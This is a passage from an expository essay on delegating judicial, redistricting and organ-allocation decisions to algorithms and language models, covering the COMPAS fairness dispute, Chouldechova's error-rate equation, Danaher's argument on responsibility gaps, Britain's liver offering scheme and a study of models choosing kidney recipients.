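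The political objection is the least convincing of these, because voters did not elect dictionary editors either, and a law that binds ordinary people arguably should mean what they would take it to mean. The objection about the judge's choices is stronger, and a comparison cited in *Generative Gap Filling* adds to it. When three models judged whether a word applied, their answers were 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, while a typical individual's were 21 to 23 points from it. Asking a model was therefore about as informative as asking one person at random, and a survey of a few dozen people would have been better.

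*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) adds that any human or computer can put words on a page, and that supporters of these methods have no plausible account of what makes those words a legitimate interpretation of law. In a small test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) found almost no connection between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether it reached the court's result. This is a problem for treating good reasoning as the mark of a legitimate interpretation, and for Moor's proposal to judge a machine's decisions under fuzzy standards by its reasons. The lack of connection would matter less in cases that the court had decided wrongly.

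### An assistant for Pakistan's judges

Pakistan has tested a language model as an adviser to judges in working courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. The first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as the second, mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts.

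Districts with more of these specially trained judges resolved more cases. A district with a typical share of them resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, so the judges do not seem to have become careless. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and people there can wait a long time for any decision.

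The trial is less informative about impartiality. Mehmood and colleagues looked for bias in the wording of judicial opinions and found little change in how the judges wrote about gender or religion. However, the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment favoured one defendant without mentioning his character, so a decision can be biased even if the written opinion shows no bias. To detect bias in outcomes, researchers would have to compare how similar people fared before judges with and without JudgeGPT.

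### Is it a fault to ignore sympathy?

Posner and Saran are inclined to think that following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a worse judge. They reason that the model decided like a law student, and most people agree that students are not qualified to be judges. If experienced judges are better at the job and depart from the formal rules more often, those departures may be part of judging well.

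Most people would still prefer judges to students, but largely because students have not learned to run a trial or question a witness, and have not seen what happens to people after a ruling. Judges are better overall, but they may also have picked up bad habits, so not every difference between them and students is to their credit. The car accident case gives some support to this suspicion. The judges often departed from the law, and sympathy did not explain why, so their departures look more like error than mercy.

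Formalism has a serious defence. Elected lawmakers can change the rules but not a judge's private sympathies. People can plan around a rule if they know courts will follow it. Sympathy is also uneven, which was Porter's worry about welfare officials, and unattractive or inarticulate defendants fare worse in court because of it. If a judge acts on sympathy but leaves it out of the written reasons, the losing side cannot answer it on appeal. A formalist would say that if mercy is appropriate, lawmakers should write it into the law so that judges can apply it openly and to everyone.

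But lawmakers do not foresee every case. A perfectly formalist judge, human or machine, would have applied Louisiana's rule and cancelled Calvin Alexander's hearing too. Posner and Saran accept that a model might be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable and emotion could cloud judgement, but they doubt there are many such cases.

How much this counts against a formalist machine depends on the question before the court. Whether an act is a crime should not depend on how likeable the defendant is, so the model and the students had the better approach to the war-crimes appeal. Sentencing is different because the law often requires judges to consider remorse, hardship or family circumstances. A model that ignored those facts would misapply the law, so even a consistent formalist would have to object. Whether a judge must also be able to feel compassion is a separate question.

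That leaves two kinds of cases in which applying the law more accurately does not help. In some, the law is clear but following it accurately produces a result that seems cruel, and people disagree about whether a judge may refuse to follow it. In others, the law is so evenly balanced that either result would be defensible, so there is no single correct answer for a model to find. Posner told his audience that in a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," though he did not claim that the human would choose better.

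## Can a procedure be neutral when people disagree about values?

Posner wants a human to settle close calls so that people can argue about the result. A defender of computers could answer that people can argue about a computer too, and can do so earlier, while people are still designing it. But if the argument has only moved from the courtroom to the design stage, the computer hasn't removed the contested judgement, and its designers' values will settle thousands of cases at once.

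### Values inside a risk score

The makers of a score like TIGER must first choose an outcome to predict. They usually choose reoffending, but a parole board might also want to know whether a prisoner would find work or support his children. The designers of a formula for allocating donated organs must likewise choose between saving the sickest patients and gaining the most years of life.

Designers then need data to stand for the outcome, and because nobody has a record of every crime, they use arrests or convictions. Suppose that 60% of released prisoners in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but the police catch five in six of them in the first neighbourhood and only half in the second. The recorded rates will be 50% and 30%. A score built on these records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier, and later arrests will seem to confirm it. Kleinberg, Ludwig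 and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, cite arrest records as a reason not to equate "algorithmic" with "objective".

Choosing which facts to count can be just as awkward. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk scores leave out sex, which can exaggerate the risk that women pose. A score that counted sex would correct this, but it would also rate a man as riskier than a woman with an identical record. Either group could reasonably object to the choice that disadvantages it.

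Someone must also decide how high a risk justifies action. Suppose that missing a reoffender is r times as bad as wrongly flagging someone harmless. For a person whose risk is q, the expected harm is rq if we leave him alone and 1 − q if we flag him. Flagging does less harm when rq is greater than 1 − q, which means when

q > 1 / (1 + r).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of r from 2.6 to more than 15. If r is 2.6, we should flag anyone whose risk is above 28%, and if it is 15, anyone above about 6%. An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied here, it would make r 0.1, and we would flag only people whose risk was above 91%. The same score, with the same accuracy, could therefore keep nearly everyone in prison or hardly anyone, depending on the r we choose.

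### The COMPAS dispute

The most disputed choice is how to define fairness between groups. In 2016 Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial risk score, was biased against black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions but kept the calculations secret, so the reporters tested the results. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

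| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's complaint rests on the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have been labeled lower risk.

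Northpointe responded by citing the second row, which shows that flagged black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend, so a judge could read the label the same way for both. ProPublica replied that this was the point of view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants whom the score had wrongly marked as future criminals.

Other critics attacked ProPublica's method. Some thought the cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large gap in the error rates at 7 too. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their data, which had raised the calculated overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The figures in the first two rows of the table are therefore probably too high. But the mistake had little effect on the last two rows, so ProPublica's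 main finding still held.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova explained the dispute with an equation that holds for any prediction of this kind:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

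The equation follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend. If FNR is 0.4, the score flags 300 of them. If PPV is 0.6, those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people, 200 of whom do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 40%. The second column below repeats the calculation for a group with a base rate of 0.3.

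| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but harmless | 200 | 120 |
| Harmless in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The score is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's standard, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet it is more than twice as likely to flag a non-reoffender in the first group as in the second. The first group has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there, and those it flags wrongly come from a smaller pool of non-reoffenders.

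With the rounded Broward County figures, the equation gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%, close to what ProPublica found. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from the difference in base rates. If PPV had been 0.6 and FNR 0.4 for both races, base rates of 51% and 39% would still have produced false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

A designer could equalise the false positive rates, but the label would then predict reoffending less reliably in one group than in the other. In the example, flagging 160 more harmless people in the second group would raise its false positive rate to 40%. Labelled people would then have a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group but only a 39% chance in the second, so a judge who treated them alike would be too harsh on the second group. The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal or if the score never flagged a harmless person,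 but no existing risk score comes close to meeting the second condition.

So Northpointe was right that the label meant about the same thing for both races, and ProPublica was right that black defendants who would not reoffend were wrongly given it more often than their white counterparts. If a court gave three years to everyone with the label and one year to everyone else, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts. Chouldechova points out that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the equation does not determine which kind of equality to prefer.

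Northpointe's defence depends heavily on the data. In the two neighbourhoods with unequal policing, the recorded base rates were 50% and 30% although people behaved identically. A score with the values of PPV and FNR used above would flag 500 people per thousand in the first neighbourhood and 300 in the second. It would pass Northpointe's test because it would be equally reliable about arrests in both, but it would flag more people in the first neighbourhood only because police watched them more closely.

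The equation also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into dangerous and safe, so human judges cannot satisfy both sides either. They make the same choice between kinds of fairness, usually without realizing it.

### Drawing districts by computer

A risk score at least predicts an event, reoffending, but no later event could prove an electoral map right. Even so, drawing electoral districts has been a favourite example of a job for an impartial computer since the 1960s. Each district elects one member of the US House of Representatives, and a party that controls the map can gerrymander it by packing its opponents into a few districts or spreading them too thinly to win. States normally redraw their maps once a decade, after the census, but Alabama Public Radio's *Republicans win the redistricting fight, now its up to voters to decide* (2026) reports that ten states had new maps for the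 2026 elections. Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from eight of them, and Democrats up to six from the other two.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed taking redistricting away from politicians. *Redistricting algorithms*, by Becker and Solomon, quotes him as saying that no standard was available for judging whether a map itself was fair, so reformers should look for a fair procedure. The process should leave no room for human choice once it had started, and the people who chose it should not be able to predict its results in any detail. Edward Forrest was less careful in 1964, when he wrote that the computer "doesn't know how to gerrymander", so its map had to be unbiased.

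In the late 1990s, the political scientist Micah Altman examined the hope that computers could draw electoral districts neutrally in *Is Automation the Answer?*. He argued that neutrality depends on the goals of a process and their effects in a particular place, as well as on the process itself. For example, a rule that favours compact districts will help whichever party's voters are spread out in a way that wins more of them, even if compactness sounds like a goal no party could object to.

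Chen and Rodden (2013), in *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, measured this effect in Florida, where the 2000 presidential election was nearly tied. Their program first treated each of the state's 6,045 voting precincts as a separate district. It picked one at random, merged it with its nearest neighbour, and repeated this until 25 districts remained. It then moved precincts across the boundaries until the populations were nearly equal. The program had no information about party or race, yet Republicans had a majority in 61% of the districts on average, and in at least 56% on every map. A version that ignored compactness favoured them slightly more.

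The cause was where people lived. Al Gore, the Democrat, won more than 80% of the vote in almost 800 precincts, most of them in cities, while George W. Bush did so in only 80. For example, with five districts of 100 voters each, Democrats could win one district by 90 votes to 10 and lose the other four by 60 to 40. Each party would have 250 votes, but Republicans would have four of the five seats.

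The Republican advantage on maps drawn without regard to party has since shrunk. In *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, Jasny, Kenny and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 such maps for each state and estimated what would happen if the national vote were tied. Republicans would come out about 14 seats ahead with the geography of 2010 and about 10 ahead with that of 2020. The simulated maps for 2020 also contained about 50 closely fought districts, compared with 34 on the real maps.

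Whether a ten-seat advantage is unfair depends on what districts are for. People who think parties with equal votes should get equal seats will want the computer to correct it, while those who think districts should represent places may see nothing to correct. To correct it, a designer would have to let the program consider party, which Vickrey's followers wanted to rule out, and choose a measure of fairness. *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'* (2025) compares eight such measures on 4.62 million maps, and they can differ on which party a map favours.

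Race raises the same question. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court majority compared a state's districting rules to the settings of an algorithm, which may include protecting incumbents or helping a party. The Court held that the opportunity the Voting Rights Act protects is whatever chance voters have of electing their candidate under the state's permissible settings. Marrinan (2026), in *Without the Voting Rights Act, Black Voting Power Will Shrink by Algorithm*, objects that race-neutral rules have a long history of shutting out black voters, and cites Louisiana's 1898 constitution. But Cohn and Washington (2026), in *Why Neutral Maps Could Empower Black Voters*, found that simulations that ignored both race and party produced about as many districts favouring minority voters' preferred candidates across the South as the Act had.

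These findings are compatible because Cohn and Washington describe what would happen if a neutral process drew the maps, while the ruling allows legislatures to ignore race and still pursue a party's interests. In the South, where black voters mostly support Democrats, a Republican legislature could break up their districts for purely partisan reasons. The effect of a race-blind procedure on minority voters therefore depends mainly on what other goals its designers give it.

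Even designers who agreed on the aim would have trouble finding the best map. There are about 706 trillion ways to divide a nine-by-nine grid into nine connected districts of equal size, and a real state is far larger. Altman showed that the general problem is so hard that faster computers are unlikely to solve it. Programs therefore look for a good map instead, and the one they find may depend on where they start. Becker and Solomon warn that someone could rerun such a program until it produced a map that suited his party, then present the result as the computer's choice. The rules would need to fix the starting point and the number of runs, and define the goals exactly. Altman mentions nearly two dozen ways to measure compactness alone.

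### Can people inspect the criteria?

Defenders of algorithms can accept all of this and still think a computer is an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that people build their values and prejudices into algorithms, but argue that these are easier to find in an algorithm than in a human mind. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why he rejected an applicant, or may not know why he did, as was perhaps true of the judges in the war-crimes experiment.

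An algorithm gives an investigator more to examine than a judge does. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "trainer", a program that learns from past cases, from the "screener" it produces, which scores new people. Someone has to give the trainer an exact outcome to predict, a list of facts to use and a set of past cases. An investigator can obtain all three and ask whether each was a reasonable choice. She can also run the screener on an applicant, change only the applicant's sex, and run it again. Nobody can do this with a judge, who will remember the first version of the case. *Spectral partitioning of graphs into compact, connected regions* (2025) similarly argues that an exactly specified program for drawing electoral maps is easier to study for bias than the decisions of the people who now draw them.

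Kleinberg and colleagues think this advantage depends on laws that require builders to keep the training data and every other component and to make them available for testing. Reading the code is not enough, they argue, because in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. Without such laws, they write, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

COMPAS met few of these conditions, since its formula was secret. Reporters still found the unequal error rates by matching its scores to court records. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues, because human judges do not usually write down a score that anyone could check this way. But the dispute continued after both sides had the numbers. Inspection can establish how often each kind of mistake happens and to whom, but people still have to decide which mistakes matter more.

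A legislature can vote on that question once it is explicit, which it cannot do with a judge's private motives. This makes the decision more accountable, though not necessarily wiser. Louisiana's legislators voted for the rule that cancelled Calvin Alexander's hearing. Anyone can read the rule and know whom to blame for it, but the people it affects most directly could not vote on it.

The reply works best for a fixed formula, because people can read, test and vote on every part of it. It works less well for a trained prediction model, such as the one in the New York bail study. Its designers can publish the outcome it predicts, the facts it uses and the cut-off, and legislators can vote on those. But nobody can explain how the model combines the facts in terms that people could debate, so people can only test what it does. Tests will find a bias that somebody thought to look for, such as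 one against women, but may miss one against a group that nobody listed.

Large language models are even harder to inspect, because nobody trained them on a stated definition of a just decision. In 2026, a writer for the Louisiana television station WBRZ asked ChatGPT how it would redraw the state's districts. According to the resulting article, *Wise or a political novice?*, ChatGPT produced a sensible list of criteria, including equal population, compactness and protection of minority representation, and warned that they could conflict. It suggested at least "one or two" districts with a black majority, but Louisiana had been fighting in court over whether there should be one or two. The list made the model's approach look open to inspection, but it didn't specify how much weight each criterion should get, which would have settled the dispute.

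A legislature could write its own criteria into the model's instructions, but the model would still have to balance them. Human judges face the same problem when a statute requires them to consider the harm, the offender's record and his remorse without specifying how much each should count. Researchers can at least test the model by changing one fact at a time, but its answers can also change with its instructions, so results under one set of instructions may not hold under another. A court would also have to keep using the version it had tested, because an updated model may decide cases differently.

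### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

Vickrey's second condition suggests another defence. Two football captains who disagree about who should have the ball first will both accept a coin toss, because neither knows how it will land. If people can agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour, they do not need to agree about the right result. Altman compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it.

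The defence works only if people can predict some of the procedure's effects but not others. Altman points out that an automatic process must reliably achieve the goals people agreed on, or it will lose its legitimacy, but must be unpredictable in everything else they care about. This is hard to arrange when the goals themselves affect the parties differently. For example, people who have read Chen and Rodden can guess which party gains from compact districts in Florida. Both parties can also now run thousands of simulations before they negotiate, so they may bargain over the criteria just as they would have bargained over the map.

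A long delay before a procedure takes effect could restore some of the uncertainty. Jasny and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2020 the geography of several Midwestern states shifted in Republicans' favor, while that of Texas, Arizona and California shifted in Democrats' favor. If legislators adopted a procedure now that took effect only after the 2030 census, they would know less about whom it would help than if it applied to the next election. But Republicans kept the national advantage throughout, so Democrats would still have a reason to hold out for different criteria.

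Criminal justice offers even less of a veil of ignorance, because most legislators and voters can be fairly sure that they will never face a parole board, and they know roughly what kinds of people will. If they choose a severe cut-off, it will mostly affect others. They also cannot agree on a definition of fairness before knowing whom it favours, because the base rates that make the definitions conflict are already public.

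An opaque model does not solve the problem just because nobody can predict its decisions from reading it. People who agree to be judged by a model whose criteria nobody can state do not know what they have accepted, whereas they would know the odds of a coin toss. Some people may also know more than others about how the model will decide. Altman expected groups with large computing resources to be the first to discover which methods worked to their advantage, and a rich litigant might do the same with a language model.

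## Should painful choices be delegated to spare people the burden?

A coin toss is attractive not only because it is unpredictable but also because nobody has to choose, which matters when the choice is painful. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may save one and think about the other for years. A computer could spare doctors this even if it chose no better than they do. Studies of accuracy and bias cannot settle whether that is a good reason to delegate, because the benefit goes to the person who would otherwise have to decide.

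### Danaher's argument

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), defends delegation on this ground. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. People often face tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss.
2. They cope by denying the loss, by delegating the choice or by taking responsibility for it themselves, and each of these has costs.
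3. Delegating to a machine costs less than delegating to a person, because a machine does not suffer over its decisions.
4. People get this saving only if they do not then look for someone to hold responsible.
5. Therefore some responsibility gaps are welcome.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine's decision causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Most writers on the subject treat such gaps as a problem.

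Danaher takes his idea of a tragic choice from the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. If someone thinks he married on a Friday and then learns from a calendar that it was a Saturday, he drops the first belief. But if he wants to spend the same summer in both Aruba and New York, and picks Aruba, he may go on wanting New York. Similarly, a doctor who saves one of two patients still feels that she failed the other.

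One could object that the doctor had no duty to save both people because she couldn't, or that her only duty was to save whoever would gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers that different values can't obviously be measured on one scale, and that one person's life cannot replace another's. Even people who doubt this may not know how to rank the values involved, and he thinks this uncertainty alone can leave a doctor wondering whether she chose rightly.

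Denying the loss is comfortable, but the comfort depends on ignorance and may not last. Taking responsibility is usually admirable, but other people may blame the chooser for a loss that nobody could have avoided. Delegation often works well. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can go to an arbitrator, and neither has to force his idea of fairness on the other. But the arbitrator then carries the burden, which can be heavy. Danaher gives the example of content moderators, who screen offensive and often traumatising posts for companies such as Facebook so that other users don't see them.

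The example supports his argument less well than it seems to. Moderators suffer largely because of what they have to look at, whereas a doctor with one ventilator suffers because she has to decide who gets it. A machine that looked at the material for moderators would help them even if every decision were easy.

Danaher limits his conclusion to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. The second condition is hard to meet because a tragic choice has no right answer to check the system against.

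### Juries, lotteries and formulas

Societies had ways of avoiding such choices long before they had computers. The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt described several in *Tragic Choices* (1978), which separates the decision about how much of a scarce thing to provide from the decision about who gets it. A society can leave the second decision to a market, to officials who answer to the public, to custom, to a lottery, or to a body like a jury, whose members represent the community, give no reasons and then disband. Each method violates some value people care about. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought societies therefore tend to switch methods when the losses under the current one become too obvious.

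In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital committee made up mostly of laypeople chose which patients would get the few available kidney dialysis machines, based partly on their income and occupation. Many people were appalled when they read about it. In 1972, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, which eliminated most of these painful choices. Before giving a tragic choice to a computer, it is worth asking whether someone could pay to end the shortage that causes it.

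Danaher considers the objection that, where the shortage is real, a lottery could do everything he wants from a machine. He draws on work by Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky about lotteries in the law. If a life raft can hold only two of three sailors, they can draw lots, and nobody has to say whose life is worth least. Danaher replies that computers are useful for running large lotteries, and that people sometimes want a decision with reasons behind it. A health service dividing money among hospitals, for example, has many facts to consider and would not want to ignore them all.

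Suppose that one patient would live 10 more years with a new organ and another would live 6. A formula that maximises years of life always picks the first and gains 10 years. A coin toss gains 8 on average. A lottery that weights each patient's chances by the years they would gain gives the first patient 10 chances in 16, and gains

(10/16 × 10) + (6/16 × 6) = 8.5 years

on average. The formula saves the most life, but it gives the second patient no chance at all. Someone has to decide whether the extra 1.5 years are worth that. So a computer can add reasons to a lottery, but the reasons bring back much of the burden that the lottery had removed. The burden has only moved from the doctor to whoever designs the formula.

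### Who answers for a machine's decision?

Danaher's argument also requires that nobody be responsible for some decisions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced this idea in 2004. Theories of responsibility normally require that a person had some control over what happened and some knowledge of it, as Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. The maker of an ordinary machine usually has both. But a machine that learns from experience may do things its makers could neither predict nor control, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for those things.

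Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because in a just war someone must be answerable for the killing. If such a weapon commits a war crime, he reasoned, its programmers could not have foreseen it, its commander did not choose the target, and people cannot sensibly blame the weapon itself.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Johannes Himmelreich argues that the commander is responsible because he controls the risk of a particular harm, even if he doesn't control the harm itself. Daniel Tigard thinks the puzzle is confused, because if we can trace the harm to a person, there is no gap, and if we can't, it wouldn't make sense to blame anybody, so nothing is missing. Steven Kraaijeveld adds that our urge to punish somebody is a poor guide to whether anybody deserves it.

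Ezio Di Nucci's objection applies more directly to Danaher. If hospital managers divided a budget badly, they would be responsible for the result, and Di Nucci cannot see why giving the job to a machine should make them any less responsible. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate may be blameless even if the machine's choice has terrible results, just as the farmers are not to blame for the arbitrator's ruling. He also thinks nobody deserves blame for the outcome of a tragic choice.

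If that last reply is right, however, the machine seems unnecessary, because we should stop blaming doctors for tragic outcomes whether or not they use a computer. Danaher answers that the habit of blaming is hard to break and that machines might help break it. His case therefore depends on how people would react in practice.

Whether there is a responsibility gap also depends on the kind of machine. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with systems that learn and then behave in ways their makers didn't expect. A fixed formula does only what its authors wrote, so there is no gap in Calvin Alexander's case. A language model is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Still, anyone who lets one decide cases knows that it may do something unexpected, and on Himmelreich's view they are responsible for taking that risk.

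### Evasion and distance

A more practical worry is that people will claim a responsibility gap where there isn't one. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the term "moral outsourcing" to describe blaming technology for harm that its creators or users caused. Danaher discusses a similar charge against Facebook, whose automated advertising system had facilitated anti-Semitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility, citing the complexity of its system.

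Danaher accepts that people will try to delegate painful choices. He wants them to discuss openly whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it, and he suggests insurance funds that would compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. The open discussion is important because officials have an interest in calling a choice tragic. Whether to release Alexander may have been a hard choice between his freedom and public safety, but whether to let him speak was not.

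In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), the engineer Mary Cummings argues that a computer can become a "moral buffer" between people, even well-meaning ones, and the consequences of their actions. One of her examples is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it as one opinion among others, but an overworked doctor may come to feel that the computer made the decision to turn off life support.

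Cummings supports this with Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% did when the person was out of sight. Distance can also be useful, though, because a surgeon who has met only one of two patients may favour that one for no good reason. Cummings also cites a flight simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer mistakes caused by trusting the automation too much. If the same holds for the people who design and supervise a decision system, telling them that nobody will hold them responsible could make its decisions worse.

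Another possibility is that facing the loss is part of choosing well. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Danaher's article sympathetically for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, compares his point about scapegoats with an argument for leaving the steering wheel out of fully self-driving cars. After a fatal crash, a passenger with a wheel might blame himself for not grabbing it, although no human could have reacted in time. His guilt would be misplaced, and it would be kind to prevent it. But if Williams was right, the doctor's regret is warranted, because she did owe something to the patient she could not save. Her regret may lead her to sit with the family or campaign for more ventilators. A machine can make the choice for her without taking on her obligation to that patient. Crootof expects to go on arguing for closing responsibility gaps.

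### How Britain allocates livers

Before 2018, a donated liver in the United Kingdom usually went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The centre then chose among its own patients by estimated need. In 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme gave much of this choice to a computer. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still decide who gets the liver.

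The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, explains that the National Health Service considered giving livers first to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest with a transplant, or to those who would gain the most from one. An invented example shows how these goals can lead to three different choices of patient. The figures are the average number of years, out of the next five, that each patient would live.

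| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| C | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

Patient A is the sickest, patient C would live longest with the liver, and patient B would gain the most from it. The health service chose to prioritize the patient who would gain the most, so B would get the liver. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation, allocating livers this way reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

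The scheme calculates the gain from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*. One statistical model predicts how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, another predicts survival after the transplant, and the score depends on the difference over five years. Each liver goes first to the patient with the highest score for it, if the doctors think it suitable.

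The formula favoured older patients. Applied to people assessed for transplants in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, it gave those aged 60 or over a median score of 1,317 and those aged 25 to 49 a median of 706, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. It predicted that the older patients would live 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 with one, and that the younger patients would live 861 days without one and 1,573 with one. Almost all of the difference in scores therefore comes from predicted survival without a transplant.

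This happens partly because the score counts only the first five years of survival, or about 1,826 days. Suppose that with a new liver a 30-year-old would live 40 more years and a 65-year-old 12 more. Given the predictions above for survival without one, the younger patient would gain nearly 38 years and the older about 11, but neither patient's score would include any time beyond the fifth year. This cutoff can disadvantage young patients even if nobody who chose it was prejudiced against them.

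The scheme can still be defended. If younger patients can wait longer, giving the first liver to an older patient may save both, provided that another liver arrives in time and the prediction is right. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, but the later record is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025. Survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

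NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, updated the estimates behind the score in 2022. In 2023, after two expert groups discussed the change, it set the factor for whether a patient was already in hospital to zero. It later began a full review and asked patients for their views. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for a calculation that independent experts had checked and the public could understand. They also wanted the review to examine how the formula treats age, and they wanted quality of life to count. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. In *NLOS*, its reply to the review committee's recommendations, it strongly agreed that the scheme had to change.

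The scheme includes a lottery. The score does not suit some patients with less common liver problems, so a random draw sends about one liver in ten to this group, and waiting time counts in choosing among them. By September 2025, the draw had sent them 491 of 4,910 livers. Because of the draw, nobody has to compare their needs with those of other patients case by case.

Doctors no longer have to choose which of their patients should come first for livers allocated under the scheme. They still choose for the other livers, so researchers could ask them whether the formula makes their work easier to bear. Danaher offers no such measurement.

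People were still responsible, however, and this helped the patients, who could trace the effect of age to those with the power to change the formula. Danaher suggests that designers might sometimes prefer an opaque system, because explicit trade-offs make the tragedy harder to ignore. An opaque liver score might have spared its designers some discomfort, but younger patients might never have learned why they were waiting. His proposal looks better in a more limited form, where people stop blaming doctors for individual outcomes but still hold the designers responsible for the formula.

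### Who gets the kidney?

A language model could make such choices without anyone writing a formula. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with participants in earlier experiments. Each question described two patients and one available kidney. In the first test, the patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many people depended on them. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

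The models mostly made the same choices as the majority of people, picking younger patients and lighter drinkers. They matched the majority less reliably on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to pick the patient with fewer. Each model's answers also varied much less than answers varied between people. People chose the less popular patient in about 17% of their answers, and the models did so in 0.2% to 6%.

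Another test asked for a choice between every pair of eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 people generally cared more about age than about drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank often and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the one who drank less often. The models' priorities were not very stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first when they could not see their earlier answers.

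The researchers then repeated the first test with the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most questions, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more often than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with an answer such as "I need more information" made little difference.

Training on human decisions helped only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each. Without the coin option, the best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a decision tree, a much simpler program that a person can often read. With the option, the trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

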